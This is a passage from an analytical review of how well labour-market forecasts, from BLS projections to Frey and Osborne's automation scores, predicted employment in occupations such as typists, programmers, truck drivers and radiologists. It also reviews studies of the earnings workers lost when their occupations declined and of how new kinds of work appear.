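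A forecaster who lowered the projection for every occupation threatened by a machine already on sale would therefore have raised many false alarms, as BLS did with electronics assemblers. The evidence for a coming decline was strongest for telephone operators, whose numbers had been falling for thirty years as customers dialled more of their own calls. It was weaker for typesetters, because desktop publishing had been on sale for only three years when BLS made its projection. But desktop publishing was selling well and was designed to let people produce pages without a typesetter, so BLS had good reason to project some decline, though not necessarily one of 66 percent. To foresee the decline in travel agents, a forecaster would have had to guess that a kind of service that had just failed would succeed in another form.

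By 1987 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) already had a current series of 35 reports on technological change in particular industries, including telephones. In the 1979 bulletin it had observed that telephone companies kept saving labour by passing tasks to the customer. Customers later took over work from typesetters, by laying out their own text, and from travel agents. In 1988 it would have been more useful to ask whether customers could soon do the work with their own machines than to ask how much faster a typesetter could work, though the answer would not have shown when the change would happen.

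### What the declines cost workers

Edin and colleagues used Swedish records that cover the whole population to estimate how much such declines hurt the people who held the jobs. They followed people from 1985, when they were aged 25 to 36, until 2013, and compared those whose occupations later declined with similar people whose occupations did not.

They identified declining occupations by comparing the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of BLS's *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, counting an occupation as declining if its US employment fell by more than 25 percent between 1984 and 2016. They then matched the US occupations to Swedish ones, partly because later Swedish records use categories too broad to separate typists from secretaries. In 1985, 13 percent of Swedish employees worked in occupations that later declined, and 8 percent in ones where the decline was linked to technology.

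They also used the *Handbook*'s forecasts to separate expected from unexpected decline. Suppose two thirty-year-olds in 1985 have the same sex, schooling, county and pay, and work in occupations with the same forecast. Only one of the occupations then shrinks. The difference in their later earnings is an estimate of the earnings lost to a decline that BLS did not foresee.

The forecasts predicted some of the decline. An earlier version of *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2019) found that by 2013, Swedish employment in the declining occupations had fallen by about 53 percent relative to the others. The gap was still about 36 percent after controlling for the forecasts, the occupations' earlier growth and their initial size, so most of the relative decline was not predictable from this information.

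Edin and colleagues found that workers in declining occupations lost about 5 percent of their total earnings over 1986–2013 compared with people of similar age, schooling and pay. The loss was about 2 percent when they also allowed for the forecasts and compared people in similar occupations and industries. Workers in declining occupations also lost about six months of employment by the first comparison and two months by the second, out of an average of 23 years in work.

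People who had been among the lowest-paid third in their occupation did much worse, losing 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and 1.2 to 1.4 years of employment. Edin and colleagues suggest that those who would earn least in a new occupation also find it hardest to move into one. Across all workers in declining occupations, unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost employment and retraining for just under a tenth. Annual losses were largest during the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s.

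The average loss was modest partly because people change occupations anyway. Only 29 percent of the sample still worked in their 1985 occupation in 2013, and starting in a declining occupation lowered that share by 4.5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the comparison. A slow decline also lets employers stop hiring instead of dismissing people. In studies of mass layoffs, Swedish workers lost 4 to 6 percent of their annual earnings over the following five to ten years, and Americans typically lost 7 to 14 percent.

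The study measures losses relative to workers in other occupations, who probably gained from the same technologies, so the losses were probably smaller relative to a world without those technologies. Sweden has strong unions and spends heavily on retraining, so the results may not carry over to other countries. Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in a US survey, but the estimates were less precise.

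The study also leaves out people who entered a declining occupation after 1985. Someone who trained as a travel agent in 1990 because BLS expected rapid growth was harmed in a different way, by choosing the wrong career on bad advice. Nobody seems to have measured that harm.

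## Programmers and other computing jobs: forecasting occupations that were new

BLS had decades of employment figures to use in forecasting the number of typists or telephone operators, but programming was still one of the newest occupations in the country when BLS described its prospects in a 1958 report on how computers would affect office work. Economist Writing Every Day's *Automation report from 1958* quotes the BLS forecast of "continued expansion in employment of programmers" over the long run. BLS reasoned that large offices would keep wanting cheaper record-keeping and faster reports for managers. The number of programmers grew from 519,000 in 1988 to 731,000 in 2000, so the forecast had the direction right for more than forty years.

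BLS did less well with other jobs in the same report. It expected the number of stenographers to keep rising, but the number fell. It also described a new computing job, the coding clerk, who converted programmers' instructions into machine language. Software soon did the conversion, which eliminated one of the first jobs that computers had created.

### The projections for 2000

By 1988 computing had several established occupations. Systems analysts worked out what a computer system should do, and programmers wrote the code. Computer operators started jobs and loaded tapes on large shared machines, peripheral equipment operators tended printers and other attached devices, and repairers fixed the hardware. BLS expected all five to grow much faster than total employment, and ranked repairers fifth, analysts thirteenth and programmers sixteenth among the fastest-growing occupations.

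The table uses Alpert and Auyer's figures. The last column gives the error that would have resulted from assuming each occupation kept its 1988 share of all jobs.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1988 | Projected change | Actual change | Absolute percent error | Error with true industry totals | Error with constant share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 519,000 | +48.1% | +40.9% | 5.1% | 27.5% | 14% |
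| Systems analysts | 403,000 | +53.3% | +62.2% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 25% |
| Computer operators | 275,000 | +29.0% | −12.0% | 46.7% | 74.8% | 38% |
| Peripheral equipment operators | 42,000 | +29.0% | −28.3% | 80.0% | 98.8% | 70% |
| Computer repairers | 71,000 | +61.2% | +14.3% | 41.0% | 54.7% | 7% |

BLS projected that there would be 1.386 million programmers and analysts, the people who designed and wrote software, and there were 1.384 million. Its projections for the three occupations that tended the machines were less accurate than assuming a constant share of jobs would have been.

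The projection for programmers was partly lucky. It would have missed by 22.8 percent if BLS had combined the true staffing ratios with its projected industry totals, and by 27.5 percent if it had combined the true industry totals with its projected ratios. BLS most likely underestimated how fast software and computer-service firms would grow and overestimated programmers' share of those firms' staff. If so, with the true industry totals it would have projected about 932,000 programmers, 200,000 too many. Programmers were already becoming a smaller part of the computing workforce than BLS expected, even though their total was still rising.

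### Why the jobs tending the machines shrank

BLS had reasoned that more office computers would need more repairers. It was right that the number of machines would grow quickly, but it took too little account of the fall in repairs per machine. Alpert and Auyer explain that better machines broke down less often and that many could diagnose their own faults. If an organisation replaces 100 computers that each need 10 hours of repair a year with 400 that each need two and a half hours, the total stays at 1,000 hours. Falling prices probably reduced repairs too, since there is little point in paying a technician for half a day when a new machine costs not much more.

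Operators probably lost work in a similar way. A large shared computer needed staff to mount tapes, start jobs in the right order and watch for faults. Operating systems took over more of the scheduling, and personal computers needed no separate operator, so computers could spread to every desk without creating operator jobs. BLS projected the same growth, 29.0 percent, for both kinds of operator, which suggests that it tied them to the growth of computing in general. Operators' share of bank staff had more than doubled in the 1970s, which was consistent with that link.

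### The missing million

The largest error concerned people whose occupations had no category of their own in the 1988 projections. BLS classed programmers as technicians, so systems analysts were the only computing occupation it projected among the professions. Statisticians added three more between 1989 and 1998, including a catch-all for "all other computer scientists" and, presumably, computer engineers. About 1 million people worked in these three occupations in 2000, which accounts for more than two-fifths of BLS's underestimate of professional jobs.

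Some of these jobs already existed in 1988, when BLS counted computer engineers as electrical engineers. In 2000 there were 246,000 fewer electrical engineers than BLS had projected, so this reclassification probably explains no more than about a quarter of the million.

Adding the occupations together avoids most of the problem created by new categories. BLS projected that programmers, systems analysts and electrical engineers would grow from 1.36 million to 2.00 million, or 47 percent. With the three new categories included, the actual total in 2000 was about 2.75 million, a rise of 102 percent. BLS foresaw less than half of the growth in this work, although its figures for programmers and analysts were each within 6 percent of the actual numbers. A forecaster in 1988 could not have projected categories that statisticians had not yet created, but could have projected computing work as a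 whole without dividing it by job title.

In a more recent case, Heppner reports that BLS projected 23 percent growth for data scientists, despite early signs of demand, and that their number grew 553 percent. Data scientists had no category of their own in the official classification until 2018, so some of that growth may come from people who already did the work under other titles.

### Programming without programmers

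While BLS projected growth, other forecasters expected programmers to become unnecessary, an idea almost as old as the occupation. Gorelik (2026), in *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*, starts with the committee that designed COBOL in 1959 and 1960, which wanted a programming language close to English that inexperienced people could use. In the 1960s Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought the occupation was more likely to become extinct than all-powerful. "More and more, computers will program themselves", he wrote, in a passage that the AI researcher Andrew Ng quotes on the blog of Willison (2025). In 1965 Simon also predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, which had not happened by 1985.

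The best-known forecast came from the computing writer James Martin. His book *Application development without programmers* (Martin, 1982) promoted tools that let people describe the result they wanted without writing out each step. In the preface, which Willison (2025) quotes, Martin argued that computers had become cheaper than people and that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking so fast that most computers would have to work "at least in part without programmers".

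Martin's premise was correct. Americans bought 2.1 million microcomputers in 1984, four times the number of programmers in the country in 1988. But the number of programmers can rise even as the number per computer falls. Most computers did end up without a programmer of their own, because their owners bought finished software that one team had written for all its customers. The growing number of computers also made it profitable to write more programs.

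Martin was describing a shortage of programmers, an odd reason to expect the occupation to end. Employers were competing hard for computer staff at the time. *Computer Manpower*, a paper from the early 1980s, reports frustrated recruiters and people who had doubled their salaries by changing jobs, and gives figures showing that starting salaries were rising.

In *The Last One*, a British magazine review, Tebbutt (1981) described a program that turned a user's menu choices into working programs of 100 to 200 lines in five or six minutes. It was called The Last One in the hope that nobody would need to write another program. Tebbutt thought that people who only wrote code would have to change jobs. But he also expected users to computerise things they "would not have dreamt of previously", and this larger market to create more work than the tool destroyed. Leontief and Duchin left this increase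 in demand out of the model they finished three years later. Programming jobs did grow, as Tebbutt expected, although The Last One contributed little to the growth.

Other forecasters expected the tools to reduce the number of jobs. A 1983 New Zealand newspaper article, *Want to be a programmer?*, quotes a Dr Boswell, who counted 38 programming aids that would "help get rid of programmers". He thought the remaining programmers would have to be smarter and do the nastier jobs. Gorelik found a 1987 article in the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* that called programming a profession with no future. Ezra Ben-Kochav, a specialist interviewed for the article, said new tools had halved the time a project took.

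Ben-Kochav may well have been right about the labour saving. If American programmers needed half as much time per program in 2000 as in 1988, and there were 41 percent more of them, they produced about 2.8 times as much software (1.41 ÷ 0.5). So the number of programmers could grow even if the tools saved as much labour as expected. Ben-Kochav also observed that operating systems were becoming easier to run, which was a good reason to expect fewer computer operators.

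The database language SQL shows how a tool can take over a large part of programmers' work without eliminating the occupation. D. Richard Hipp, who created the SQLite database, remembers when companies paid COBOL programmers to write software for searching large data sets. With SQL, a short specification is enough. Programmers did not go away, he says in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, but "the job changed a little bit". Programmers presumably had plenty of other work, since companies had many more uses for software than they could pay for, whereas typists had little other work when managers began typing their own letters.

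Forecasts of the end of programming have continued. In 2023 the computer scientist Matt Welsh wrote in *The End of Programming*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that the end of classical computer science was coming, this time because of AI.

### One title shrank and another grew

Martin and Ben-Kochav were partly right about the job title. Official statistics separate computer programmers, who write code from someone else's design, from software developers, who work out what users need and then design and build the software. Gorelik uses the household survey to track the number of full-time employees in both occupations.

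| Occupation | 2000 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | about 700,000 | 425,000 | −39% |
| Software developers | about 700,000 | 1,710,000 | +144% |
| Both | about 1,400,000 | 2,135,000 | +53% |

Suppose a company employs two analysts who write specifications and ten programmers who turn them into code. Better tools make coding faster, and the company finds it simpler to have each person both design and code a feature. It now employs fifteen software developers. It has gone from ten programmers to none, but it produces more software, and most of the former programmers may still work there.

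Relabelling of this kind probably explains some of the change in the national figures, but it can't be the main reason that developers' jobs grew. Even if all 275,000 lost programming jobs were relabelled as developers' jobs, they would account for only about a quarter of the roughly one million that developers gained. The two occupations together also grew more than three times as fast as total employment, which rose by about 15 percent.

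BLS counted 121,200 programmers in 2024, the fewest since 1980, and about 1.7 million software developers. It projected that developers' jobs would grow by another 15 percent over the following decade. The drop from 425,000 programmers in 2019 is mostly due to a change of source. BLS gets its counts mainly from employers, who probably record many self-described programmers as developers. Because of the change of source, the similar figures for developers in 2019 and 2024 do not show that growth stopped.

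Gorelik, who teaches in a computer science department, concludes that every generation of tools automated some of the work of writing code and left people to decide what the software should do. This fits the figures well, but it describes past tools, which could do little of that deciding. His claim that the line "never stopped climbing" also holds only for software work as a whole. Someone who trained in 2000 to write code to other people's designs entered a shrinking occupation, even if it was easier to leave than typing was for a typist.

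### How economists measure new work

Computing is one source of new work, meaning job titles and tasks that did not exist at the time of a forecast. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues measured new work across the US economy from 1940 to 2018. The census asks people to describe their jobs in their own words. Coders look up each description in an index of about 35,000 job titles, which assigns it to one of several hundred occupations. When coders keep finding a title that fits nothing in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add.

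Autor and colleagues compared each edition of the index with the one before and removed titles that only reworded existing ones. For example, "software applications developer" did not count as new because the index already had "software developer". "Artificial intelligence specialist" first appeared in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. Many of the new titles had little to do with technology, such as "tattooer" in 1950 and "sommelier" in 2010.

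The census doesn't publish how many people hold each title, so it has to be estimated. If an occupation has 200 titles and 50 of them are new, the method assumes a quarter of its workers do new work. By this estimate, about 60 percent of workers in 2018 had job titles that were not in the index in 1940. The share was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers.

These estimates are approximate. Autor and colleagues checked the method against the 1940 census, for which researchers can read what each person wrote. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the increase was smaller than the method assumes. The Census Bureau also doesn't systematically remove old titles, so the index can't be used to measure how much work has disappeared. Many new titles are specialisations of old jobs. Solar photovoltaic electricians are still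 electricians, for example, so failing to imagine solar panels would not have made a 1940 forecast of the number of electricians wrong.

Estimates for single decades are much less certain. Using data from Autor and colleagues, Esposito and Zhang (2026) report in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8 percent of work in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4 percent in 2000. The economist Jeffrey Lin, who developed the method, had earlier estimated 8.2 and 4.4 percent, using a different baseline for each decade. The share of new work tripled between the two decades in the first set of estimates and almost halved in Lin's, so it is hard to say whether the spread of personal computers sped up the creation of new work.

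### Old employers and new ones

Esposito and Zhang also used census records of firms' ages to examine where jobs appeared during the computing era. Firms that already had employees before 1978 had 5.7 million fewer jobs in 1998 than in 1978. Firms that first hired somebody in 1978 or later gained 43.1 million jobs and held 42 percent of all payroll jobs in 1998. If a forecaster in 1978 had asked every existing employer how many people it would employ in 20 years, and had received only accurate answers, the forecaster would have predicted a loss of 5.7 million jobs. Total employment grew by 37.4 million.

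This alone is weak evidence about the effects of technology. A fixed group of firms tends to shrink because some close and no new ones can join, and many of the new employers must have been restaurants and shops that hired people for familiar work. Esposito and Zhang therefore compared 84 industries by their exposure to automation, measured by how many automation patents related to the work done in them. In industries where exposure was one standard deviation higher, existing firms had lost about 5 percentage points more employment by 1982, as a share of the industry's 1978 total. Newer firms had gained less than 1 point more, too little to distinguish from zero.

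By 1998 the estimated extra loss at existing firms was 9.4 points (standard error 6.6) and the estimated extra gain at newer ones was 5.9 points (standard error 7.2), so neither estimate differs clearly from zero. There is fairly good evidence that the losses came early, although 1982 was also the bottom of a deep recession. The evidence that new firms later made up for these losses in the same industries is weak.

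### Do forecasters undercount new work?

Whether a forecast can account for new occupations depends on its method. Roessner's method subtracted labour savings from the workload of existing clerical jobs, so it left out jobs that didn't exist yet. As a forecast of total employment, it would always be too pessimistic unless some other error offset this omission.

BLS projects total employment first, so leaving out new titles does not by itself make its total too low, but it does put jobs in the wrong occupations. In the 1988 projections, BLS in effect counted many future computer engineers and computer scientists in other occupations across the economy. BLS also projects catch-all categories, such as "all other managers", which can include some of the titles that appear later.

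Forecasters who start from existing jobs could add an allowance for kinds of work that don't have names yet. The two sets of estimates for the 1980s and 1990s range from about 4 to 11 percent of jobs per decade, which would have been 6 to 16 million jobs in 2000. But most new titles belong to occupations that already exist, so adding the allowance to a forecast that includes growth in those occupations would count many of the jobs twice. The allowance also wouldn't help a student decide which new occupation to train for.

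Even a forecast that allowed perfectly for new jobs would not show who would get them. In 1958 BLS reported that most companies chose employees who already knew the firm's work and trained them as programmers. But many employers were reluctant to pay for women's training, because so many women stopped working when they married or had children. Women did much of the clerical work that computers were taking over, so the people most affected had less chance of getting the new jobs.

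The same problem appeared in the 1990s. Typists lost about half a million jobs between 1988 and 2000, while the three new computing categories had twice that many workers in 2000. The totals don't show who filled those jobs, but Autor and colleagues' results make it unlikely that many were typists. From 1940 to 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations. After 1980 it was mostly in well-paid professional jobs, and new work for people without a college education moved largely into low-paid personal and health services. Personal care and home health aides gained 438,000 jobs between 1988 and 2000, so a typist without a degree was probably more likely to move into that work than into computing.

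New work also doesn't necessarily appear where machines remove old work. Autor and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations to separate inventions that do a worker's tasks from those that improve or extend what the worker can offer. Inventions that extended an occupation's services led to new job titles and higher employment in it, while those that did its tasks reduced employment and did not lead to new titles.

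New jobs can also arrive too late for the people who need them. Part of the delay is only in the records, because the census adds a job title once enough people use it, and a new firm enters payroll statistics only when it hires somebody. But some of the delay is real, and Esposito and Zhang cite Frey's warning, in his history of automation, that adjustment can take a generation, which is longer than most displaced workers have left before they retire.

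## Forecasts built from lists of tasks, 2003 to the 2010s

Most of the forecasts so far estimated how many people an occupation would employ in ten or fifteen years. This method required data on a technology already in use. BLS analysts could extend or bend the trend in tellers' share of bank staff only because banks had used cash machines for years. From about 2003, some economists listed the tasks in a job, judged which ones a machine could do, and used the result to say which jobs were in danger. This let them assess a technology that nobody had bought yet. Roessner had tried something similar in the 1980s with his six clerical functions, but the later researchers had government databases describing the tasks and skills of almost every American occupation.

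### Routine and non-routine tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, wanted to explain why firms that bought computers also hired more graduates. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, such as moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. A task was non-routine if nobody understood its rules well enough to write them down, even if people found it easy. Their examples of non-routine tasks were driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque.

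They also separated cognitive tasks from manual ones, giving four groups. They expected cheaper computers to replace people in both kinds of routine task and to make people who solve problems or manage others more productive. They expected little effect on non-routine manual work, such as cleaning and truck driving. American data for 1960 to 1998 fitted this account. People began doing less routine work in the 1970s, mostly in the industries that were computerising fastest, with little sign of the shift in the 1960s. They estimated that their model explains 60 percent of the shift in demand towards graduates between 1970 and 1998.

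While that explained the past, Levy and Murnane came closer to a forecast in their book *The New Division of Labor* (2004), which listed the work that computers would leave to people. The list included solving problems that have no rule-based solution, complex communication such as persuading or explaining, and physical tasks that require constant adjustment to the surroundings, such as driving. They found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind a driver's behaviour, in a passage that Handel quotes in *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*.

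Nobody discovered the rules, but in 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile off-road race run by the US Defense Department's research agency. The winner relied on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples. Autor, Levy and Murnane had mentioned this kind of software in a footnote, but observed that it had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Their test of what a computer could do depended on whether a programmer could write down the rules, so it stopped working once engineers found another way to build software.

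Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and banks' machines read handwritten cheques. Language models write computer code and persuasive prose. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models scored 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, while people averaged 56 percent. Physical work in changing surroundings, such as cleaning a house, is the part of the 2004 list that has held up best, though robots are improving there too. The list failed as a set of permanent limits within about twenty years, but it was a much better guide to the next ten or fifteen years, which is what someone choosing a career in 2004 needed to know about.

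### Truck drivers

After the 2005 race, truck drivers became a favourite example of workers whom machines would soon replace. Handel's 2022 article gives 1.80 million heavy truck drivers in 2008 and 1.96 million in 2018, an 8.9 percent rise, while total employment rose 6.6 percent. BLS had projected a 12.9 percent rise in truck drivers. In 2019 there were 2.03 million, and BLS projected 2.06 million for 2029, but the number had already reached about 2.2 million by 2024.

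Levy and Murnane were therefore wrong about what machines could do but right, for at least twenty years, about drivers' jobs. Handel's slides suggest why a forecast can be wrong about a technology and still right about employment. BLS researchers distinguish between a technology that is feasible, one that somebody sells, and one that firms have widely adopted, and they don't change a projection on feasibility alone. Companies began running trucks without a driver on Texas highways only in 2025. But a forecaster who waits for firms to adopt a machine will be late when they adopt it quickly, as BLS was with typists.

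### Jobs that could move abroad

The Princeton economist Alan Blinder used lists of tasks to ask which jobs a company could move to another country. In a 2006 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he suggested that 28 to 42 million American service jobs might eventually be susceptible to such moves. He then read each occupation's description in O*NET, the Labor Department's database of tasks and skills, and gave the occupation a score out of 100, which he admitted was subjective.

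He used his own judgement because earlier researchers had calculated rankings mechanically from the database's numerical ratings, and some results were absurd. Lawyers and judges ranked among the easiest jobs to move abroad, while data entry keyers and telephone operators ranked as almost impossible to move.

Blinder put about 8 million workers in occupations he called highly offshorable and another 21 million in ones he called offshorable. The two groups made up 22 percent of US jobs, or 29 percent including a group of harder cases. He was estimating how many jobs could move abroad within a decade or two, and did not claim that they all would.

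In 2019 Adam Ozimek, then chief economist at the freelancing website Upwork, checked what had happened to the 26 highly offshorable occupations for which he had data. Over about a decade, fifteen had gained jobs and eleven had lost them, for a net loss of under 200,000. The merely offshorable group had gained more than 1.5 million jobs. Blinder's scores had some predictive value, since the occupations he thought most vulnerable did worse than the next group. Computer programmers were at the top of his list, and BLS attributes most of their decline to offshoring, although firms also retitled many programmers as developers. But as a forecast of lost jobs, 29 million was far too high.

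### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne combined Blinder's judgement with the mechanical approach. They argued that machine learning had made the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks obsolete, and used the 2003 examples of driving and handwriting to show how quickly this had happened. In their view, software could now take over almost any task, given enough data, unless the task involved one of three bottlenecks: perceiving and handling awkward objects, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

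For "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne first labelled 70 of 702 occupations by hand. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each occupation's O*NET description and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the whole job, assuming that large amounts of data were available. They labelled an occupation 1 if it could and 0 if it could not, and chose only occupations whose label they felt confident about. Thirty-seven got a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, dishwashers and accountants, and the other 33, including surgeons, lawyers and plumbers, got a 0.

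Next they described every occupation by nine O*NET ratings that stood for the bottlenecks:

- finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces
- originality and knowledge of fine arts
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

They then trained a classifier, a program that learned from the 70 examples how the nine ratings go with the labels. The classifier gives each occupation a number, f, which is similar for occupations with similar ratings, and converts it into a probability:

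probability = 1 / (1 + e^−f)

An f of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and an f of about 0.85 gives 0.7. Frey and Osborne called occupations at 0.7 or above high-risk. These occupations accounted for 47 percent of US jobs in 2010. Occupations between 0.3 and 0.7 accounted for 19 percent, and those below 0.3 for 33 percent.

To check the classifier, the researchers trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked them correctly 89 percent of the time. This shows that the researchers had labelled the occupations consistently, but not that the labels were right, because nobody compared them with what had happened to any of the jobs.

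### What is wrong with the number

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, re-examined each step of Frey and Osborne's method. Some of the labels look careless. Frey and Osborne labelled accountants automatable, although the database lists tasks such as interviewing staff, supervising audits and advising managers. They also assumed that the data would be available, but gathering information is an important part of many of the professional jobs they labelled automatable.

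Frey and Osborne believed that the need for dexterity protects a job from automation, yet occupations needing more dexterity came out with a higher risk. The labels probably caused this. Ten of the eleven factory and transport occupations among the 70 labelled by hand got a 1, meaning automatable. These included sewing machine operators and electronics assemblers, whose jobs had been hard to automate because they require dexterity.

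The share of jobs counted as high risk also depends on the probability cut-off. Coelli and Borland calculate that it is 64 percent with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31 percent with a cut-off of 0.9. Most occupations had probabilities near 0 or 1, which Frey and Osborne read as a forecast of two waves of automation with a lull between them. Coelli and Borland think this pattern comes from the type of model and from labels split almost evenly between 0 and 1, in which case the predicted lull is an artefact of the method.

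A rival estimate of 9 percent, by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, is no more reliable. They used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, arguing that two people with the same job title may do different work. Coelli and Borland found that the estimate is probably too low because the survey sorts workers into only 39 broad groups, which blurs the differences between occupations.

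Frey and Osborne estimated that machines could do 47 percent of jobs, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They made "no attempt" to estimate how many jobs would be automated, and left out wages, the cost of machines, regulation, new jobs and the kind of growth in demand that had kept tellers employed. However, they also suggested reading the probabilities for each occupation as a rough timeline, and expected machines to replace most workers in transport, office support and production. Their forecast therefore includes a testable order, with telemarketers (0.99) replaced well before surgeons (0.004).

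They also forecast that technology would be unable to automate creative and social work for a decade or two. Writers scored 0.04 and editors 0.06, against 0.90 for roofers. Generative AI began producing fluent prose within ten years, as Broady and colleagues point out, and nobody has built a robot that replaces roofers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in 2017 that the scores implied that the number of grounds-maintenance workers would fall from a million to 50,000, although no robots were doing those jobs at the time.

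### Three tests against employment

Coelli and Borland compared the scores with the growth of 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018, giving larger occupations more weight. On its own, the score had some predictive value. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew about 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0. High-risk occupations still grew by 7.4 percent, compared with 10.9 percent for the rest.

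They then added the four groups from 2003, assigning each occupation to one by its broad type. Office and sales jobs, for example, counted as routine cognitive, and factory and transport jobs as routine manual. With the groups included, the gap associated with the score shrank to 2.7 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The score and the groups overlap heavily, since the score rated 81 percent of routine cognitive employment as high-risk but only 12 percent of non-routine cognitive employment.

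The older theory didn't do very well in this test either. Office and sales jobs grew by about 1 percent, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. Routine manual jobs, which were also predicted to do badly under the theory, grew about as fast as professional ones. The four groups together explained about 8 percent of the variation in growth between occupations, and the score alone explained 2 percent. The test also covered only five years of steady recovery, a short and rather favorable period for testing a claim about one or two decades.

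Handel's 2022 article examined 27 occupations that works on automation had used as examples. Employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, close to the 7.8 percent that BLS had projected. This match slightly overstates the accuracy of the projection, because BLS had expected total employment to grow by 10.1 percent and it grew by 6.6 percent. BLS had therefore expected these occupations to grow more slowly than average, but they grew slightly faster.

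Handel also separated the occupations that earlier computers had affected from those that only robots and AI were likely to affect. The table shows the change in employment from 2008 to 2018.

| Occupations | Projected by BLS | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 10 that mainly robots and AI threatened | +8.7% | +13.9% |
| 17 that earlier computing had also affected | +7.1% | +2.7% |
| All US jobs | +10.1% | +6.6% |

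The second group lagged well behind the average, which suggests that older technology was still removing jobs while most writers were focused on newer technology. The largest surprise in the first group was warehouse and freight labourers. BLS expected their number to fall by 0.8 percent, but it rose by 27.5 percent as online shopping grew.

In his slides, Handel compares BLS's projections with Frey and Osborne's scores and concludes that BLS better predicted how the three risk groups would change in size over eight years. He worked for BLS and was judging its projections against a rival's, but the result is hardly surprising, because BLS was forecasting employment and Frey and Osborne said that they were not. His more useful estimate is that the high-risk share of jobs is likely to fall by 2 to 4 percentage points between 2010 and 2030.

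The Chicago Fed working paper by Broady and colleagues, published in July 2026, covers 2019 to 2024 and is the test most favourable to the scores. Broady and colleagues took the 80 occupations at the top and bottom of a ranking of how much Microsoft's Copilot chatbot could help with the work, and matched 70 of them to Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The means in the table are theirs, and the medians come from their list of occupations.

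| Risk group | Occupations | Mean change in jobs | Median change | Occupations that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 21 |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 11 |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 8 |

Low-risk occupations did better than the others, as the scores implied. The means exaggerate the gap because they count every occupation equally, regardless of size. Prosthodontists, a tiny group of dentists whose number grew by 55 percent, raise the low-risk mean a lot. Without fashion models, up 131 percent, the high-risk mean would be about −6 percent, the same as for the moderate group. The sample also leaves out the many occupations in the middle of the Copilot ranking, and the pandemic fell inside the period. The results are modest evidence that the low-risk group was safer, but they provide no evidence that the scores distinguish high-risk occupations from moderate-risk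 ones.

### Radiologists

The best-known forecast about a single occupation in these years came from Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, software would read scans better than they could. Others agreed, and Handel quotes an article in a leading radiology publication which suggested that in a few years there might be "no specialty called radiology".

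The American Medical Association counted 36,493 radiologists in patient care in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, a radiology research group, counted about 37,500 enrolled to treat Medicare patients in 2023. The two counts use different definitions, but neither suggests a collapse. Radiologists' share of all doctors fell from 4.55 percent in 2010 to 4.26 percent in 2019. That decline began before hospitals could have been using much of this software, and Handel thinks its causes need more study.

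Hinton was largely right about the software. Many studies have found that it interprets images as well as radiologists do, or better. He was wrong about employment, because reading images is only part of a radiologist's job and an ageing population needs more scans. There were at least as many practising radiologists in 2023 as in 2016.

Frey and Osborne's method couldn't have produced Hinton's forecast about radiologists. They rated physicians and surgeons as one occupation, labelled it 0 (not automatable), and gave it a 0.004 probability of automation. That low probability matched what happened to radiologists' jobs, but it rested on the belief that machines couldn't match doctors' skills, a belief that was already becoming outdated in radiology.

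### Do the scores at least rank occupations correctly?

One defence of scores like these is that they put jobs in the right order, even if they don't reliably predict how many jobs will go or when. ITIF, a think tank sceptical of claims about mass job loss, offers a rough check in *Oops*. Between 2013 and the end of 2021, higher-risk occupations tended to grow more slowly, but the correlation was only 0.26 in size, where 1 would be perfect. Employment of insurance underwriters, near the top of the risk ranking, rose 16.4 percent, while employment of recreational therapists, at the bottom, fell 8.9 percent.

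If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 would mean that the score would correctly identify the slower-growing of two random occupations about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. On the same assumption, the rank correlation of 0.43 that Stekler and Thomas found for BLS's projections for 2000 works out at about 65 percent. The comparison is loose because the periods and lists of occupations differ, but it gives no reason to prefer the scores to ordinary projections.

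The ranking was also right about some jobs for the wrong reason. Telemarketers had one of the highest risk scores, and their number fell by 51 percent between 2008 and 2018. BLS attributes most of the decline to caller ID and "do not call" lists, which let people avoid the calls.

Other jobs rank too low because the nine ratings measure how hard the worker's tasks are for a machine, and a list of those tasks doesn't show whether customers could take them over. Travel agents scored 0.10 and desktop publishers 0.16, presumably because the work calls for persuasion or originality, but travellers and writers had already begun doing much of it themselves.

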